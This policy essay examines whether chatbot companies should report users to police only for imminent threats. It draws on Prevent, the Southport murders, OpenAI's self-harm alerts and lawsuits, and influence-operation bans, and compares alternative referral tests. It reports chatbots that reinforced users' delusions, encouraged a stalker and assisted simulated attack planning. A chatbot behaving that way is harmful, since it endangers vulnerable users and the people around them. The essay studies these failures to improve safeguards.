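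The ISD results show how easily concern about extremism can extend to ordinary politics. The high-risk responses from mainstream chatbots included roughly 17 cases each of encouraging "political action" and validating conspiracy theories. Political action meant legal activity such as protesting or supporting a fringe candidate. Worrying is reasonable when a chatbot urges someone who fears "white genocide" to organize, but calling the police about a person for going to a legal protest would be wrong.

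Arguing with a user's belief is a much milder response for a chatbot. The conspiracy experiments suggest that this often works, and nobody outside the conversation learns about the belief. It carries some risk, because a company that corrects its users' politics has a lot of influence over many people. Chatbots should probably dispute only false factual claims, which also seems to work best. They can refuse practical help with violence whatever the user believes.

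Referral should require some sign that the person is moving towards violence, such as the warning behaviours that threat assessors look for. Dukić and colleagues take a similar position. They would reserve legally mandated or permitted reports to the authorities for a "credible and imminent risk of serious harm", but they also want companies to build "referral pathways below the threshold of imminent harm". Those pathways need someone to receive the referrals, and Britain has spent two decades trying to provide that.

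### Prevent, a programme without an imminence threshold

Prevent began in 2003 and operates in England, Scotland and Wales. A person can be referred, screened and passed on for early intervention even if no attack is close. Anyone can make a referral, and schools, hospitals, councils and prisons have a legal duty to consider the need to stop people from being drawn into terrorism. Counter-terrorism police screen each referral. Anderson quotes guidance that they should gather more information if there is "a reasonable suspicion that a Prevent issue is present (however minor)". They can then pass the case to Channel, an early-intervention scheme, if they have reasonable grounds to believe the person is vulnerable to being drawn into terrorism.

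Local councils chair the Channel panels, which bring together police, teachers, health services and social workers. A panel can arrange a mentor, mental health care or help with housing. The person, or a child's parent, has to consent. That makes Channel much milder than an arrest, so panels can act on weaker evidence.

Channel adopted 512, or 7%, of the 6,922 referrals made to Prevent in the year to March 2024. The median age of those referred was 16. Referrals then rose to a record 10,293 in the year to September 2025, according to Eastern Eye's *Children aged 11 to 15 lead extreme right-wing referrals, data shows*. England's Children's Commissioner found that 79% of the 4,715 referrals of children in 2024–25 did not progress through the programme.

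A closed referral isn't necessarily a mistake, because most people whom Prevent turned away in 2023–24 were directed to another service. But the police keep a record for at least six years after closing a case, so a 13-year-old who said something foolish in class may still be on file at 19. Prevent referrals don't appear on employers' background checks, which limits the harm.

Anderson accepts that only a tiny proportion of those referred will ever engage in terrorism and that "only hindsight can reveal their identities". The programme's failures are also much easier to see than its successes. Channel has supported almost 5,000 people since 2015, and nobody can say how many of them would otherwise have attacked someone.

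In 2014 a school in Croydon referred Ali Harbi Ali to Prevent, and Channel adopted his case. Ali hid his real beliefs at his first meeting with a mentor, and the further meetings that the police had commissioned never took place. In 2021 he murdered the MP David Amess. Anderson found that Prevent had made many errors, but he could not say that avoiding them would have stopped the murder.

### Southport

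On 29 July 2024 Axel Rudakubana, then 17, murdered three girls at a children's dance workshop in Southport, in north-west England, and injured eight other children and two adults. Staff at his school had referred him to Prevent three times. The first, in 2019, followed internet searches he made at school. Officers spoke to him and closed the case in January 2020. They closed the second, about his social media posts, within 17 days in February 2021. A third followed that April. The police sent none of the three referrals to Channel.

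An assessor had recommended gathering more information after the first referral, but the police never reached that stage, and Anderson concluded that they should have. The Southport Inquiry (2026), chaired by the former judge Adrian Fulford, went further and found that all three cases should have gone to Channel, based on what the police should have known. In the Home Office's *Government Response to Phase 1 of the Southport Inquiry* (2026), the government accepted that Channel should have received the case at the first referral and that officers should have considered the whole history when the later referrals arrived.

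Officials gave two main reasons for the closures. In *The Southport Inquiry*, her April 2026 statement to Parliament as home secretary, Shabana Mahmood said the police had thought him unsuitable because he had no fixed ideology, although the guidance at the time did not require one. The police had also judged each referral separately. An imminence threshold can go wrong in much the same way if reviewers check each conversation for signs that an attack is close but never look at how the user has changed over a year.

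Fulford's most important conclusion was that no agency took charge of the danger Rudakubana posed to other people. Police, social services, mental health teams and Prevent passed the case around in what he called an "inappropriate merry-go-round". They also lost information on the way. Rudakubana's school did not send Prevent his browsing history with the first referral, even though his searches were the reason for the referral.

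An earlier trigger did not prevent the attack, but this does not show that a later one would have done better. On 17 March 2022 police found Rudakubana on a bus with a knife, and he told them he had wanted to stab someone. That would satisfy almost any imminence threshold, but the police did not arrest him. Fulford concluded that officers with a remotely adequate understanding of his history would have arrested him and, in all probability, searched his home. They could then have found the seeds he had bought for making ricin and the terrorist material on his computer.

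The early referrals could have provided that history. If someone had kept his records together, the officers who found him on the bus would have known that he had already attacked a pupil at his former school and had alarmed his teachers for years. An early warning can be useful even if nobody can act on it at the time, as long as it reaches whoever deals with the next one.

Nobody knows whether Channel would have changed him. He might have refused to take part or, like Harbi Ali, told a mentor what the mentor wanted to hear. The government has since required senior police to approve the closure of any repeat referral, and has published guidance that a clear ideology is not necessary. ASIS, a security-industry association, reported that 56% of referrals had no identified ideology and that Channel adopted only 7% of those. Officials are also piloting ways to deal with people who fall below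 Prevent's threshold but still need attention.

Chatbot companies could refer many more such people. The Home Office's *Prevent programme factsheet 2026* (2026) acknowledges that the rise in cases has already put pressure on the system. In 2023–24 Prevent received about one referral for every 9,600 people in Great Britain. A chatbot with 1.2 billion users that referred people at the same rate would send about 125,000 cases a year to authorities around the world, compared with the roughly 800 implied by OpenAI's figure for the third quarter of 2026. Most of the 125,000 would concern people the company had never met, and many would go to countries with no equivalent of Channel, where the police alone would have to handle them.

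## Self-harm, stalking, influence operations and health misinformation

Chatbot companies encounter some other slow-building harms far more often than planned attacks or attempts to make pathogens. The role of imminence conditions in companies' responses varies widely among these harms. They play no visible part in OpenAI's response to covert propaganda and only a small part in its response to suicidal users, but they may have kept some stalking victims from being warned. Meta even applied the word "imminent" to false health claims whose effects might be months away.

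### Self-harm and delusion

In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show signs of possible psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these rates correspond to 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week, with some overlap. OpenAI cautioned that small differences in measurement could change the estimates considerably. It does not appear to have published newer ones.

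Very few of these people are about to die. The World Health Organization estimates that 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021. If ChatGPT's users died by suicide at the global rate, about 1,400 would die each week. Even if all 1,400 had shown signs of planning in ChatGPT that week, they would be about one in 850 of the people OpenAI counted. Clinicians have no reliable way to tell who is in danger within days, so a company needs responses that are mild enough to use with everyone who shows the signs.

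ChatGPT's replies meet that condition. OpenAI trains it to refuse instructions for self-harm and to suggest a helpline, whether or not the danger seems imminent. But in August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked better in short exchanges and that parts of the safety training could degrade as a conversation got longer. ChatGPT might suggest a hotline at the first mention of suicide but give a harmful answer many messages later. It could also miss delusions. If someone who had not slept for two nights said he was invincible and could drive around the clock, ChatGPT might reinforce the idea by responding with curiosity.

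On the day OpenAI published this, the parents of Adam Raine sued the company. Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents allege that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Both claims could be true, but OpenAI then had no system for alerting parents, whether or not the danger was imminent.

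OpenAI has since reported large improvements, mostly on its own tests. In October 2025 it said its latest models had stayed over 95% reliable in difficult long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) then reported that safe responses in long conversations had improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. A rate above 95% cannot rise by half, so the second test was probably much harder. The company's notes on a user's earlier conversations should also help, but it keeps them only for a limited, unspecified time, so they may be gone when the next warning sign appears.

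ChatGPT also reminds people to take breaks. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that in nearly half of the teenagers' conversations where a reminder appeared, the user paused or stopped within five minutes. Some would have stopped anyway, so the reminder's effect is unclear.

OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes a system that can alert parents well before a danger is imminent. Software looks for signs that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm, and trained staff review the case. If they see acute distress, they alert any linked parents who have not opted out. OpenAI accepted that some alerts would be false alarms and argued that this was better than staying silent. It was still working out a much more drastic step, contacting the emergency services, which it reserved for cases where it detected "an imminent threat to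 life" and could not reach a parent.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that adults must name their trusted contact in advance and that the contact must accept within a week. Before any alert, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Staff then review the case, aiming to do so within an hour. The contact learns that self-harm came up in a worrying way but does not see the chat.

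This protects privacy fairly well, but it doesn't help people with nobody to name, who may be at higher risk. It also covers only self-harm, so Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT had endorsed his paranoia for months, might never have triggered an alert by talking about a plot against him.

OpenAI's published rules provide for no outside report if an adult without a trusted contact writes that he will kill himself tonight, because the company refers cases to the police only for harm to others. ChatGPT can urge him to call for help, but he has to make the call. An imminence threshold would allow more intervention than the present policy does, though whether that would save lives depends on who responds in person.

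Alerts can also fail to arrive. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, testers talked explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's. None of these accounts triggered an alert, and alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. ChatGPT also failed to suggest help in more than a quarter of the mental health cases where the testers thought it should.

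OpenAI told reporters that alerts can take hours to become active after a parent links an account, and that much of the testing may have ended before then. This explanation fits the results from the older accounts, which had presumably had more time. But the institute's parent organization, Common Sense Media, replied that some of the new accounts had been linked for long enough, Geo News reports. If the institute is right that alerts depend on accumulated history, the system could detect a teenager's slow decline but miss a teenager who mentions suicide for the first time. An imminence threshold has the opposite fault, because it can miss the slow decline.

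### Stalking and harassment

Stalking law is already designed for harm that builds up. Neither the main US federal statute nor California's criminal law requires an attack to be imminent. The federal statute punishes a "course of conduct", which means two or more acts that show a continuing purpose. Prosecutors must show, among other things, that the conduct put someone in reasonable fear of death or serious injury, or that it caused or could be expected to cause substantial emotional distress. California's law also requires a credible threat, but a pattern of behaviour can imply one.

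A pattern matters because each act can look harmless on its own. Brett Dadig, a 31-year-old podcaster from the Pittsburgh area, pleaded guilty in March 2026 to 11 counts of cyberstalking, interstate stalking and interstate threats for conduct that lasted from May to November 2025 (U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Pennsylvania, *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking*, 2026). Prosecutors had alleged that he harassed 11 women across more than five states, and that ChatGPT encouraged him to keep making his podcast despite the "haters" and to visit more gyms to find women (404 Media, *ChatGPT Told a Violent Stalker to Embrace the 'Haters,' Indictment Says*).

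Advice to visit a gym is fine for most lonely men but harmful for one who is harassing the women he meets there. A chatbot can tell the difference only if it uses what the man has said before. Dadig's guilty plea establishes that he stalked people, but not how much ChatGPT's encouragement contributed. He was also making threats on a public podcast, so the police could find out about him without OpenAI.

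OpenAI may have had much more important information in another case. A California woman is suing the company as Jane Doe, according to The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner’s delusions*. She says her ex-boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur, became increasingly delusional over months of intensive ChatGPT use. She alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions and helped him persecute her, and that OpenAI ignored three warnings.

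Doe's complaint alleges that in August 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the man for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and closed his account. The next day, a human reviewer decided this was a mistake and restored the account, although the man's chats named people he was targeting. Doe says OpenAI warned none of them, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. OpenAI replied that it had continued to strengthen ChatGPT's responses in sensitive moments.

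If Doe is right, OpenAI's first mistake was lifting the ban, which had nothing to do with imminence. Its silence towards her better illustrates the problem with the threshold, because a man can ruin a woman's life for half a year with messages to her employer and friends without posing the imminent threat of serious physical harm that OpenAI then required for a referral.

But timing was probably a smaller obstacle than the type of harm. If a man has harassed someone every week since May, more harassment next week is both likely and imminent. Such harassment failed the 2025 test mainly because it was not serious physical harm. The April 2026 wording, "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", could cover it if OpenAI counts severe distress as harm. The Florida cyberstalking referral shows that OpenAI reports some stalkers.

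Timing matters more when stalking leads to murder. In *Stalking and Intimate Partner Femicide* (1999), Judith McFarlane and colleagues found that 76% of 141 American women killed by a current or former partner had been stalked in the year before their death. This suggests that there is often a long period in which someone could help the victim. The proportion of stalkers who kill is far smaller than 76%.

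In a stalking case, the best person to warn may sometimes be the victim. She knows about the calls and visits, the company may know what the user plans to do next, and either could look minor alone. A warning also lets her decide whether to go to the police. But the company would have to identify her correctly, and many people write bitter things about a former partner to a chatbot so that they don't send them to the partner. Before warning anyone, a company should probably look for signs that the user is contacting or watching her, such as a description of where she parked that morning.

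### Influence operations

OpenAI acts against covert propaganda without waiting for any particular harm. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who tried to use ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The reports also described a much larger effort to silence critics of the Chinese government, with forged documents, thousands of fake accounts and at least hundreds of staff.

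OpenAI compared the reports with activity it could find online, banned the account and published its findings. An imminence test would have made little sense here because the harm from propaganda rarely occurs on a particular day, except perhaps just before an election. Propaganda may gradually frighten dissidents into silence or make voters distrust each other.

The company could act early partly because a ban is much milder than a call to the police. It can publish a description of a network without naming private individuals, and doing so helps other platforms find the same fake accounts. Critics who argue that AI companies generally wait until harm is imminent are therefore wrong about influence operations, which cause some of the slowest-building harms.

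But acting early did not stop the campaign. The operators had other AI models, including ones they ran themselves, and after the ban OpenAI could no longer see their status reports. AI-written text also isn't usually what makes propaganda spread. OpenAI found that posts from the same batch got anywhere from almost no views to tens of thousands, depending mostly on how popular the posting account was. A social media company may achieve more by removing one popular account than OpenAI can by banning the person who writes for it.

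The same publication describes scammers, probably in Cambodia, who ran a fake dating service for Indonesian men and used ChatGPT to write reports listing each victim and how much money they hoped to take from him. OpenAI could see these reports and banned the accounts, but its description of the case does not mention warning the men. The ban did not depend on imminence, but if nobody warned the victims, the scammers could have kept using the same list to defraud them.

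### Health misinformation

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, used an imminence threshold when it removed false health claims during the COVID-19 pandemic. It took down claims that it thought contributed to a risk of "imminent physical harm". This led to a dispute that raised many of the same issues as the present one.

In October 2020 a French user posted a video in a Facebook group with more than 500,000 members. The post attacked France's drug regulator for refusing to authorize hydroxychloroquine with an antibiotic to treat COVID-19, and called the combination a cure that was saving lives elsewhere. About 50,000 people saw it. Facebook took it down, arguing that people who believed in a cure might ignore health guidance or medicate themselves. It then referred the case to the Oversight Board, which Meta funds and whose rulings on individual posts Meta has agreed to follow.

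The Board ordered Facebook to restore the post in January 2021. It found that Facebook had not shown the harm was imminent, because the drugs required a prescription in France, the user had not urged anyone to take them without one, and the post was meant to change government policy. The Board also found the rule too vague and asked why a warning label would not have been enough.

Those reasons concern how likely a reader was to be hurt and whether something milder would work, not how soon anyone would fall ill. The Board was probably right about this post, but judging posts one at a time can miss the total harm. Suppose one viewer in 10,000 got hold of the drugs illegally, and one in 100 of those died. This post would then cause an expected 0.05 deaths, and a reviewer could reasonably clear it and each of a thousand like it, but together the thousand would cause an expected 50 deaths.

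Meta addressed the combined harm of many posts by banning specific claims, so reviewers did not have to predict the effect of each post. By July 2022 it was removing about 80 claims and had taken down 27 million pieces of content. When Meta asked the Oversight Board whether to continue, the Board advised in April 2023 that the company should keep removing claims likely to contribute directly to "imminent and significant physical harm" while the global health emergency lasted, but reassess each of the 80.

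The World Health Organization ended the COVID-19 emergency on 5 May 2023, and the next month Meta dropped its COVID-19 misinformation rules except in countries that still had their own emergency declarations. A false claim about vaccines was about as dangerous to someone who believed it the day after the emergency ended as the day before. But an official declaration is easy to check and outside Meta's control, so it is harder for the company to interpret loosely than a judgement about what is imminent.

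Meta solved the timing problem differently in its vaccine rule, which covers false claims likely to contribute to "imminent vaccine refusals". A parent who reads such a claim may cancel an appointment tomorrow, while the child may not catch measles for years, if ever. Like American courts in buried-waste cases, Meta treats the exposure to danger as imminent even when the illness is distant.

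## Tests that could replace imminence

Critics who want to abolish the imminence threshold for police referrals have to say what should take its place. Some proposals change the trigger for a referral. Others change who hears about the user first, or what the chatbot does. Three invented users help to compare them:

- Tom writes at six in the evening that he will stab people tonight at a bar, which he names.
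- Neil starts asking about past mass shootings in January. In March he asks when his gym is busiest and writes that the people there have it coming. In May he asks which rifles he could legally buy. He never mentions a date, and he stops writing in June.
- Vera spends a month asking expert questions about how bird flu could spread more easily between people. She states no intention and won't say where she works.

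An imminence threshold allows a call to the police about Tom, but probably never about Neil or Vera.

### Keeping imminence for the police

In its report *Between 988 and 911*, New York University's Center on Tech Policy proposes keeping the imminence threshold and adding milder responses below it. According to a summary by the Social Science Research Council, companies would refer a user to the government after a human reviewer had found a credible, specific and imminent threat of serious violence. They would use their own discretion about content that is concerning but not clearly illegal, and 988, the US suicide and crisis line, could support users in crisis. Each company would have to publish and follow a policy on escalating violent cases, but would have no general duty to monitor conversations.

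This would avoid most of the objections to compulsory scanning. But the proposed condition for a referral is stricter than OpenAI's current one, which doesn't require the user to mention a target, a means or a time. The proposed condition would not have allowed a referral about the Tumbler Ridge attacker in June 2025 on any ordinary reading of "imminent". Only the milder steps would have been available in her case, and a company that wrote a weak policy and followed it in good faith would presumably comply.

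The milder steps also have to work. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reports research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer users to help. Even a chatbot that always suggested 988 would do little for Neil if he didn't think he was in crisis.

A California bill, AB 1988, would make some of these steps compulsory for companion chatbots. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026), the bill covers any statement that reasonably indicates an "intent or desire" to harm oneself or others. After the first such statement, the chatbot would have to show a warning and contact details for the 988 crisis line. After a second such statement within 72 hours, it would have to stop replying until a human moderator had read the exchange and decided what to do, which could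 include notifying the authorities. The bill had reached the state Senate by 21 May, according to CalMatters' *AB 1988* (2026).

No step in the bill requires imminence, but the 72-hour window suits a sudden crisis much better than slow planning. Neil's worrying messages come about two months apart, so he might get a warning or two but never a pause. A man who writes twice in one evening that he would love to strangle his boss would lose access to the chatbot until a moderator reviewed his case. The bill would also require companies to monitor conversations, which the NYU framework deliberately avoids.

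### Asking only for a credible risk of serious harm

A simpler proposal is to drop the timing condition and refer anyone who poses a credible risk of serious harm. Prosecutors Against Gun Violence, a coalition of American prosecutors, came close to asking for this in its letters to AI companies of 3 December 2026. According to ABC News, the coalition complained that many platforms neglect to "alert law enforcement to significant risks" and wanted companies to refer serious threats.

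It is unclear whether the prosecutors meant to abandon imminence altogether. *New York prosecutors press AI companies to block help with gun violence* (2026) describes the same request as one for "emergency referrals when warranted", and an emergency usually involves some urgency. The prosecutors also asked for meetings, for audits of the companies' firearm policies, and for chatbots to withhold advice on building untraceable guns or avoiding background checks.

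None of the companies appears to have replied publicly by 5 December. Some gun owners are likely to object. On the day of the letters, the gun-rights site Bearing Arms published *Could Asking ChatGPT About Guns Put You on Law Enforcement's Radar?* (Edwards, 2026), which discussed the privacy risk to gun owners.

A credible-risk test would probably catch Neil in May, when his question about rifles follows a remark about the people at his gym. It is close to the duty that California's courts imposed on therapists in 1976. But the decision would then depend almost entirely on the word "credible", and reviewers can disagree about that as easily as about "imminent". The family of a girl wounded at Tumbler Ridge alleges that twelve OpenAI employees flagged the attacker's posts as indicating imminent risk, according to Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT under scrutiny as Florida investigates campus shooting*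 (2026). If that is true, people at the same company read the same messages and reached opposite conclusions about timing. A rule without the word "imminent" would have removed one source of disagreement, but reviewers would still have had to judge whether the attacker meant what she wrote.

False alarms would also increase, because someone can seem capable of violence for years but close to it for only a few days at a time.

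### Judging patterns across conversations

Reviewers could instead use structured professional judgment, as threat assessors do. They would read a user's conversations as a whole, compare them with a fixed list of warning behaviours, and take hard cases to outside experts. They could also use this method within a credible-risk test to decide whether a risk is credible.

OpenAI already does part of this. Rijo reports that the company's reviewers consider the surrounding conversation and "any relevant patterns of behavior over time", and that the company said in October it relies on "mental health and behavioral experts" for difficult cases.

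The method suits Neil's case. Thousands of hunters ask which rifles they can buy, so a reviewer can learn little from his May message without seeing the one from March. Conversations can also gradually become more harmful. When researchers posing as teenagers moved from airing grievances towards planning an attack, chatbots often became more dangerous as the conversation went on, according to eWeek's *AI Chatbots Help Teens Plan Violence, Study Reveals*.

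However, no one seems to have published a test of how well reviewers can apply warning behaviours to chat logs. OpenAI hasn't published its criteria either, so outsiders can't tell whether its reviewers follow a tested method or their instincts. Reading a whole history also takes much longer than reading one message, and the team already struggles to keep up.

### Telling someone other than the police

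A company could send a worrying case to an intermediary who can find out more before involving the police. The prosecutors' letters mention mental health crisis teams as one alternative. In a Psychiatric Times interview about suicidal users, the psychologist Ursula Whiteside suggested that chatbot companies help fund crisis services so that counsellors can take over conversations directly. She wants the chatbot to find out first whether someone plans to act today or has thoughts that come and go. Every user would then get some help, and the kind of help would depend on the urgency.

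A handoff to a counsellor places little burden on a user who agrees to it, but Neil might not agree. OpenAI could also extend its trusted-contact alerts from self-harm to violence, but the contact might be the person in danger, given that Van Rootselaar and Stein-Erik Soelberg both killed their mothers.

The more ambitious version is an independent clearing house, modelled on the one for child sexual abuse material, to which companies would send worrying cases. Its staff, including threat assessors and clinicians, could look for other reports about the same person, check official records if the law allowed it, and decide whether to close the case, arrange help or call the police. They might also link a banned user to his new account at another company. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, published in November 2026, accepts that stopping online predators requires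 coordination between many organizations. Stopping people who plan attacks with several chatbots probably requires it too.

Whether a clearing house would be worth having depends on how well the companies themselves screen. In the earlier false-alarm calculation, a company referred 107 future attackers and 1,200 harmless people a year. Suppose a clearing house screened out 90% of the harmless people but also 20% of the attackers. The police would hear about 86 attackers and 120 harmless people, so 42% of reports would concern an attacker, up from 8%.

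The clearing house would also have dismissed 21 attackers. If the police stop half of the attackers they hear about, those dismissals allow about 11 more attacks. Sparing 1,080 harmless people is only as good as preventing about two attacks, at the earlier rate of 500 wrongful referrals to one attack. On these numbers, the clearing house would do more good than harm only if it missed no more than 4% of attackers.

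With the less accurate detector and reviewers, the clearing house becomes the better choice. It would spare 54,000 people, which is as good as preventing 108 attacks, and allow about seven more attacks. But it would need a much larger staff. If each case took a specialist one day, the first company's cases would require about six people and the second company's about 270.

These figures assume that a clearing house does nothing for the people it doesn't report. If a clinician phoned some of them, more misses would be acceptable. The clearing house should not handle cases like Tom's, because he could be at the bar before anyone opened his file. A central file on tens of thousands of people, most of whom have done nothing, would also be an obvious target for hackers and governments, so it would need short deadlines for deletion.

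### Changing what the chatbot does

OpenAI's announcement of 30 October 2026 is mainly about ChatGPT's own behaviour. When a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will be more cautious with information they could misuse, according to Bot Mutiny. It will also give all users less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their reason for asking and even if the detail is available elsewhere online. It will not reconstruct an attack or explain how the attacker got weapons, Constantin reports. Teenagers will not get practical information about weapons or security systems, even if nothing suggests that they intend violence.

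In the same announcement, OpenAI introduced a new ability for ChatGPT to end chats that fixate on violence, which may be followed by account pauses. OpenAI said it would begin rolling out all these measures within weeks.

Some of this would affect Neil in January, long before any referral rule would, because he begins by asking about past shootings. It might help even if he could find the same facts with a search engine, because technical information from a chatbot also gives people planning attacks "a feeling of power", according to a source who spoke to Mother Jones.

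AI developers can choose how their models respond. In tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Claude discouraged would-be attackers in 76% of its responses, while Perplexity assisted them in 100% and Meta AI in 97%, according to ASIS.

The largest limitation is that nobody outside the company learns anything. If ChatGPT ends Tom's chat at six, he can still go to the bar. Ending the chat could also cut off a conversation that was calming him down, or lead him to use a chatbot with weaker safeguards.

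OpenAI has not defined the warning signs or said how far back "recent" goes. If it covers only the past few weeks, Neil's remark about the gym will no longer count by the time he asks about rifles. An announced safeguard may also fail in practice. The Youth AI Safety Institute tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August and found that some protections had got worse.

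The prosecutors want a stricter rule, under which a chatbot would switch to a "crisis protocol" if a user showed an interest in firearms along with violent or suicidal intent. The user couldn't undo the switch by calling the conversation role play. This might have mattered in the Florida State University shooting. Mother Jones reports that the accused gunman's chats show he was suicidal in the months before he asked about the safety on his gun.

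But it would have mattered only if the protocol carried over from one chat to the next, and it isn't clear from the published accounts of the letters whether it did. If the protocol ends with the chat, a user can escape it by starting a new one. But someone who was suicidal at 19 might still be unable to ask about a hunting trip at 30 if it never ends. A sensible version would probably last for months and let a human reviewer lift it.

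### Requiring less when the harm would be worse

Another approach ties the trigger to severity, so that a possible mass killing requires less evidence about when it will happen than a possible punch does. The Supreme Court of Canada allowed something like this in *Smith v. Jones*, which lets judges give more or less weight to imminence depending on the case. OpenAI's 2025 statement that it may report "egregious cases" of biological misuse suggests a similar approach.

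The idea has a simple mathematical form. Let *p* be the chance that a user will attack if nobody intervenes, *r* the chance that a referral stops a real attacker, *h* the number of people the attack would kill, and *c* the harm of a wrongful referral, measured in deaths. A referral does more good than harm on average if:

*p* × *r* × *h* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

Suppose that referrals stop half of attackers and that 500 wrongful referrals are as bad as an attack that kills five people, so *c* is 0.01. To justify a referral, the chance of an attack then has to exceed about one in 50 if the attack would kill one person, one in 500 if it would kill ten, and one in 500,000 if it would kill 10,000.

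Timing is no longer a separate condition, but it still matters because a close date can raise *p* and telling the police too late lowers *r*. If waiting would bring better evidence at no risk, the company should still wait.

This test is weak because nobody can tell a one-in-500,000 chance from a one-in-50-million chance by reading messages, yet the first would justify a referral and the second would not. Severity is also easy to exaggerate, since a bored teenager can threaten to kill millions of people as easily as one. Reviewers should therefore judge severity by what the person could plausibly do, and require some specific evidence about that person however severe the harm would be.

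### The three users compared

To compare false alarms, suppose that Tom, Neil and Vera all mean to kill people, and that each has harmless counterparts who write much the same things:

- Twenty people write what Tom writes without meaning it.
- Two hundred people resemble Neil in March. By May, only 50 of them still do.
- Ten thousand scientists and students ask questions like Vera's, and 100 of them also won't say where they work.

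Suppose also that experts who read whole histories can clear 20 of the 50 people who still resemble Neil in May, and that a clearing house can clear 90% of the harmless people it looks into. The company keeps every account open.

| Test | Tom | Neil | Vera | Harmless people affected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imminence alone | Police tonight | No report | No report | 20 reported to the police |
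| Imminence, with milder steps below it | Police tonight | Suggestion to call 988 in March | At most a step inside the company | 20 reported to the police |
| Credible risk of serious harm | Police tonight | Police in May | No report | 70 reported to the police |
| Structured judgment | Police tonight | Case opened in March, police in May | Case opened, no report | 50 reported to the police |
| Clearing house, with urgent cases sent straight to the police | Police tonight | Clearing house in March | Clearing house within the month | 50 reported to the police, after the clearing house has looked into 300 |
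| Changes to the chatbot only | Chat ended tonight | More cautious answers from January | Refusals | Nobody reported, but up to 10,220 get worse answers |
| Severity-scaled trigger | Police tonight | Police in March | Specialist police unit within the month | 10,220 reported, or 320 if a report also requires specific evidence about the person |

Tom meets the criteria for referral under every rule, so his case gives no reason to prefer one rule to another. Focusing the debate on people like him will make imminence look like a better test than it is.

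Vera's case depends mostly on whether the report reaches someone who understands biology. Her questions alone shouldn't trigger a report, because 10,000 scientists and students ask them too. Reporting all these users would be worth it under the formula if one in 10,001 were going to kill 10,000 people, but that number is invented, and a real company couldn't check it.

The tests differ most over Neil. Under both the credible-risk test and structured judgment, the company waits until May to report him, which reduces the number of harmless people reported who sound like him from 200 to 50 or fewer. I think structured judgment works best in his case if the company can keep following it, because the company would notice him in March without having to report everyone who sounds like him that month. In practice, the company may well have banned him by May.

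### Bans and keeping watch

OpenAI says it aims to "immediately revoke access" when it finds that a user has committed an offence that warrants a ban. If it banned Neil in March and he stayed away, nobody at the company would see his question about rifles in May, so both tests that rely on that question would miss him.

If the company bans Neil in March, it must therefore either say nothing and lose track of him, or report him then, along with up to 200 harmless people. If it waited until May, it would report 50 harmless people.

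The alternative is to leave the account open and monitor it. Over those two months, reviewers would read what Neil writes about his gym, but also about his health, his marriage and his friends, who never agreed to this. They would also read the chats of 200 people who pose no danger. The Pulitzer Center reports that a woman who used to review chats for OpenAI felt as if she read people's diaries for a living.

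Comparisons with therapists support some loss of privacy, but not this much. The law professor Ryan Calo argues that therapists' confidentiality doesn't necessarily hold when harm is pending, according to UW Tech Policy Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026). But a therapist who is worried about a patient can talk to him about it, and she doesn't continue the appointments to collect evidence.

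If companies monitor flagged accounts, their published policies should say that they may do so for a limited time. They should also set an end date for each case, restrict who can read the messages, and delete the file if nothing further happens. The police should not direct the monitoring without a warrant, since that could turn a private company's review into a government search.

With a clearing house, the company could ban Neil in March and refer his case the same day. The clearing house's staff could speak to him or his family and check whether he had bought a gun, without anyone reading his chats for another two months. Until such a body exists, a company about to ban someone like Neil must either tell the police or tell no one, unless he has a parent or another trusted person it can safely tell.
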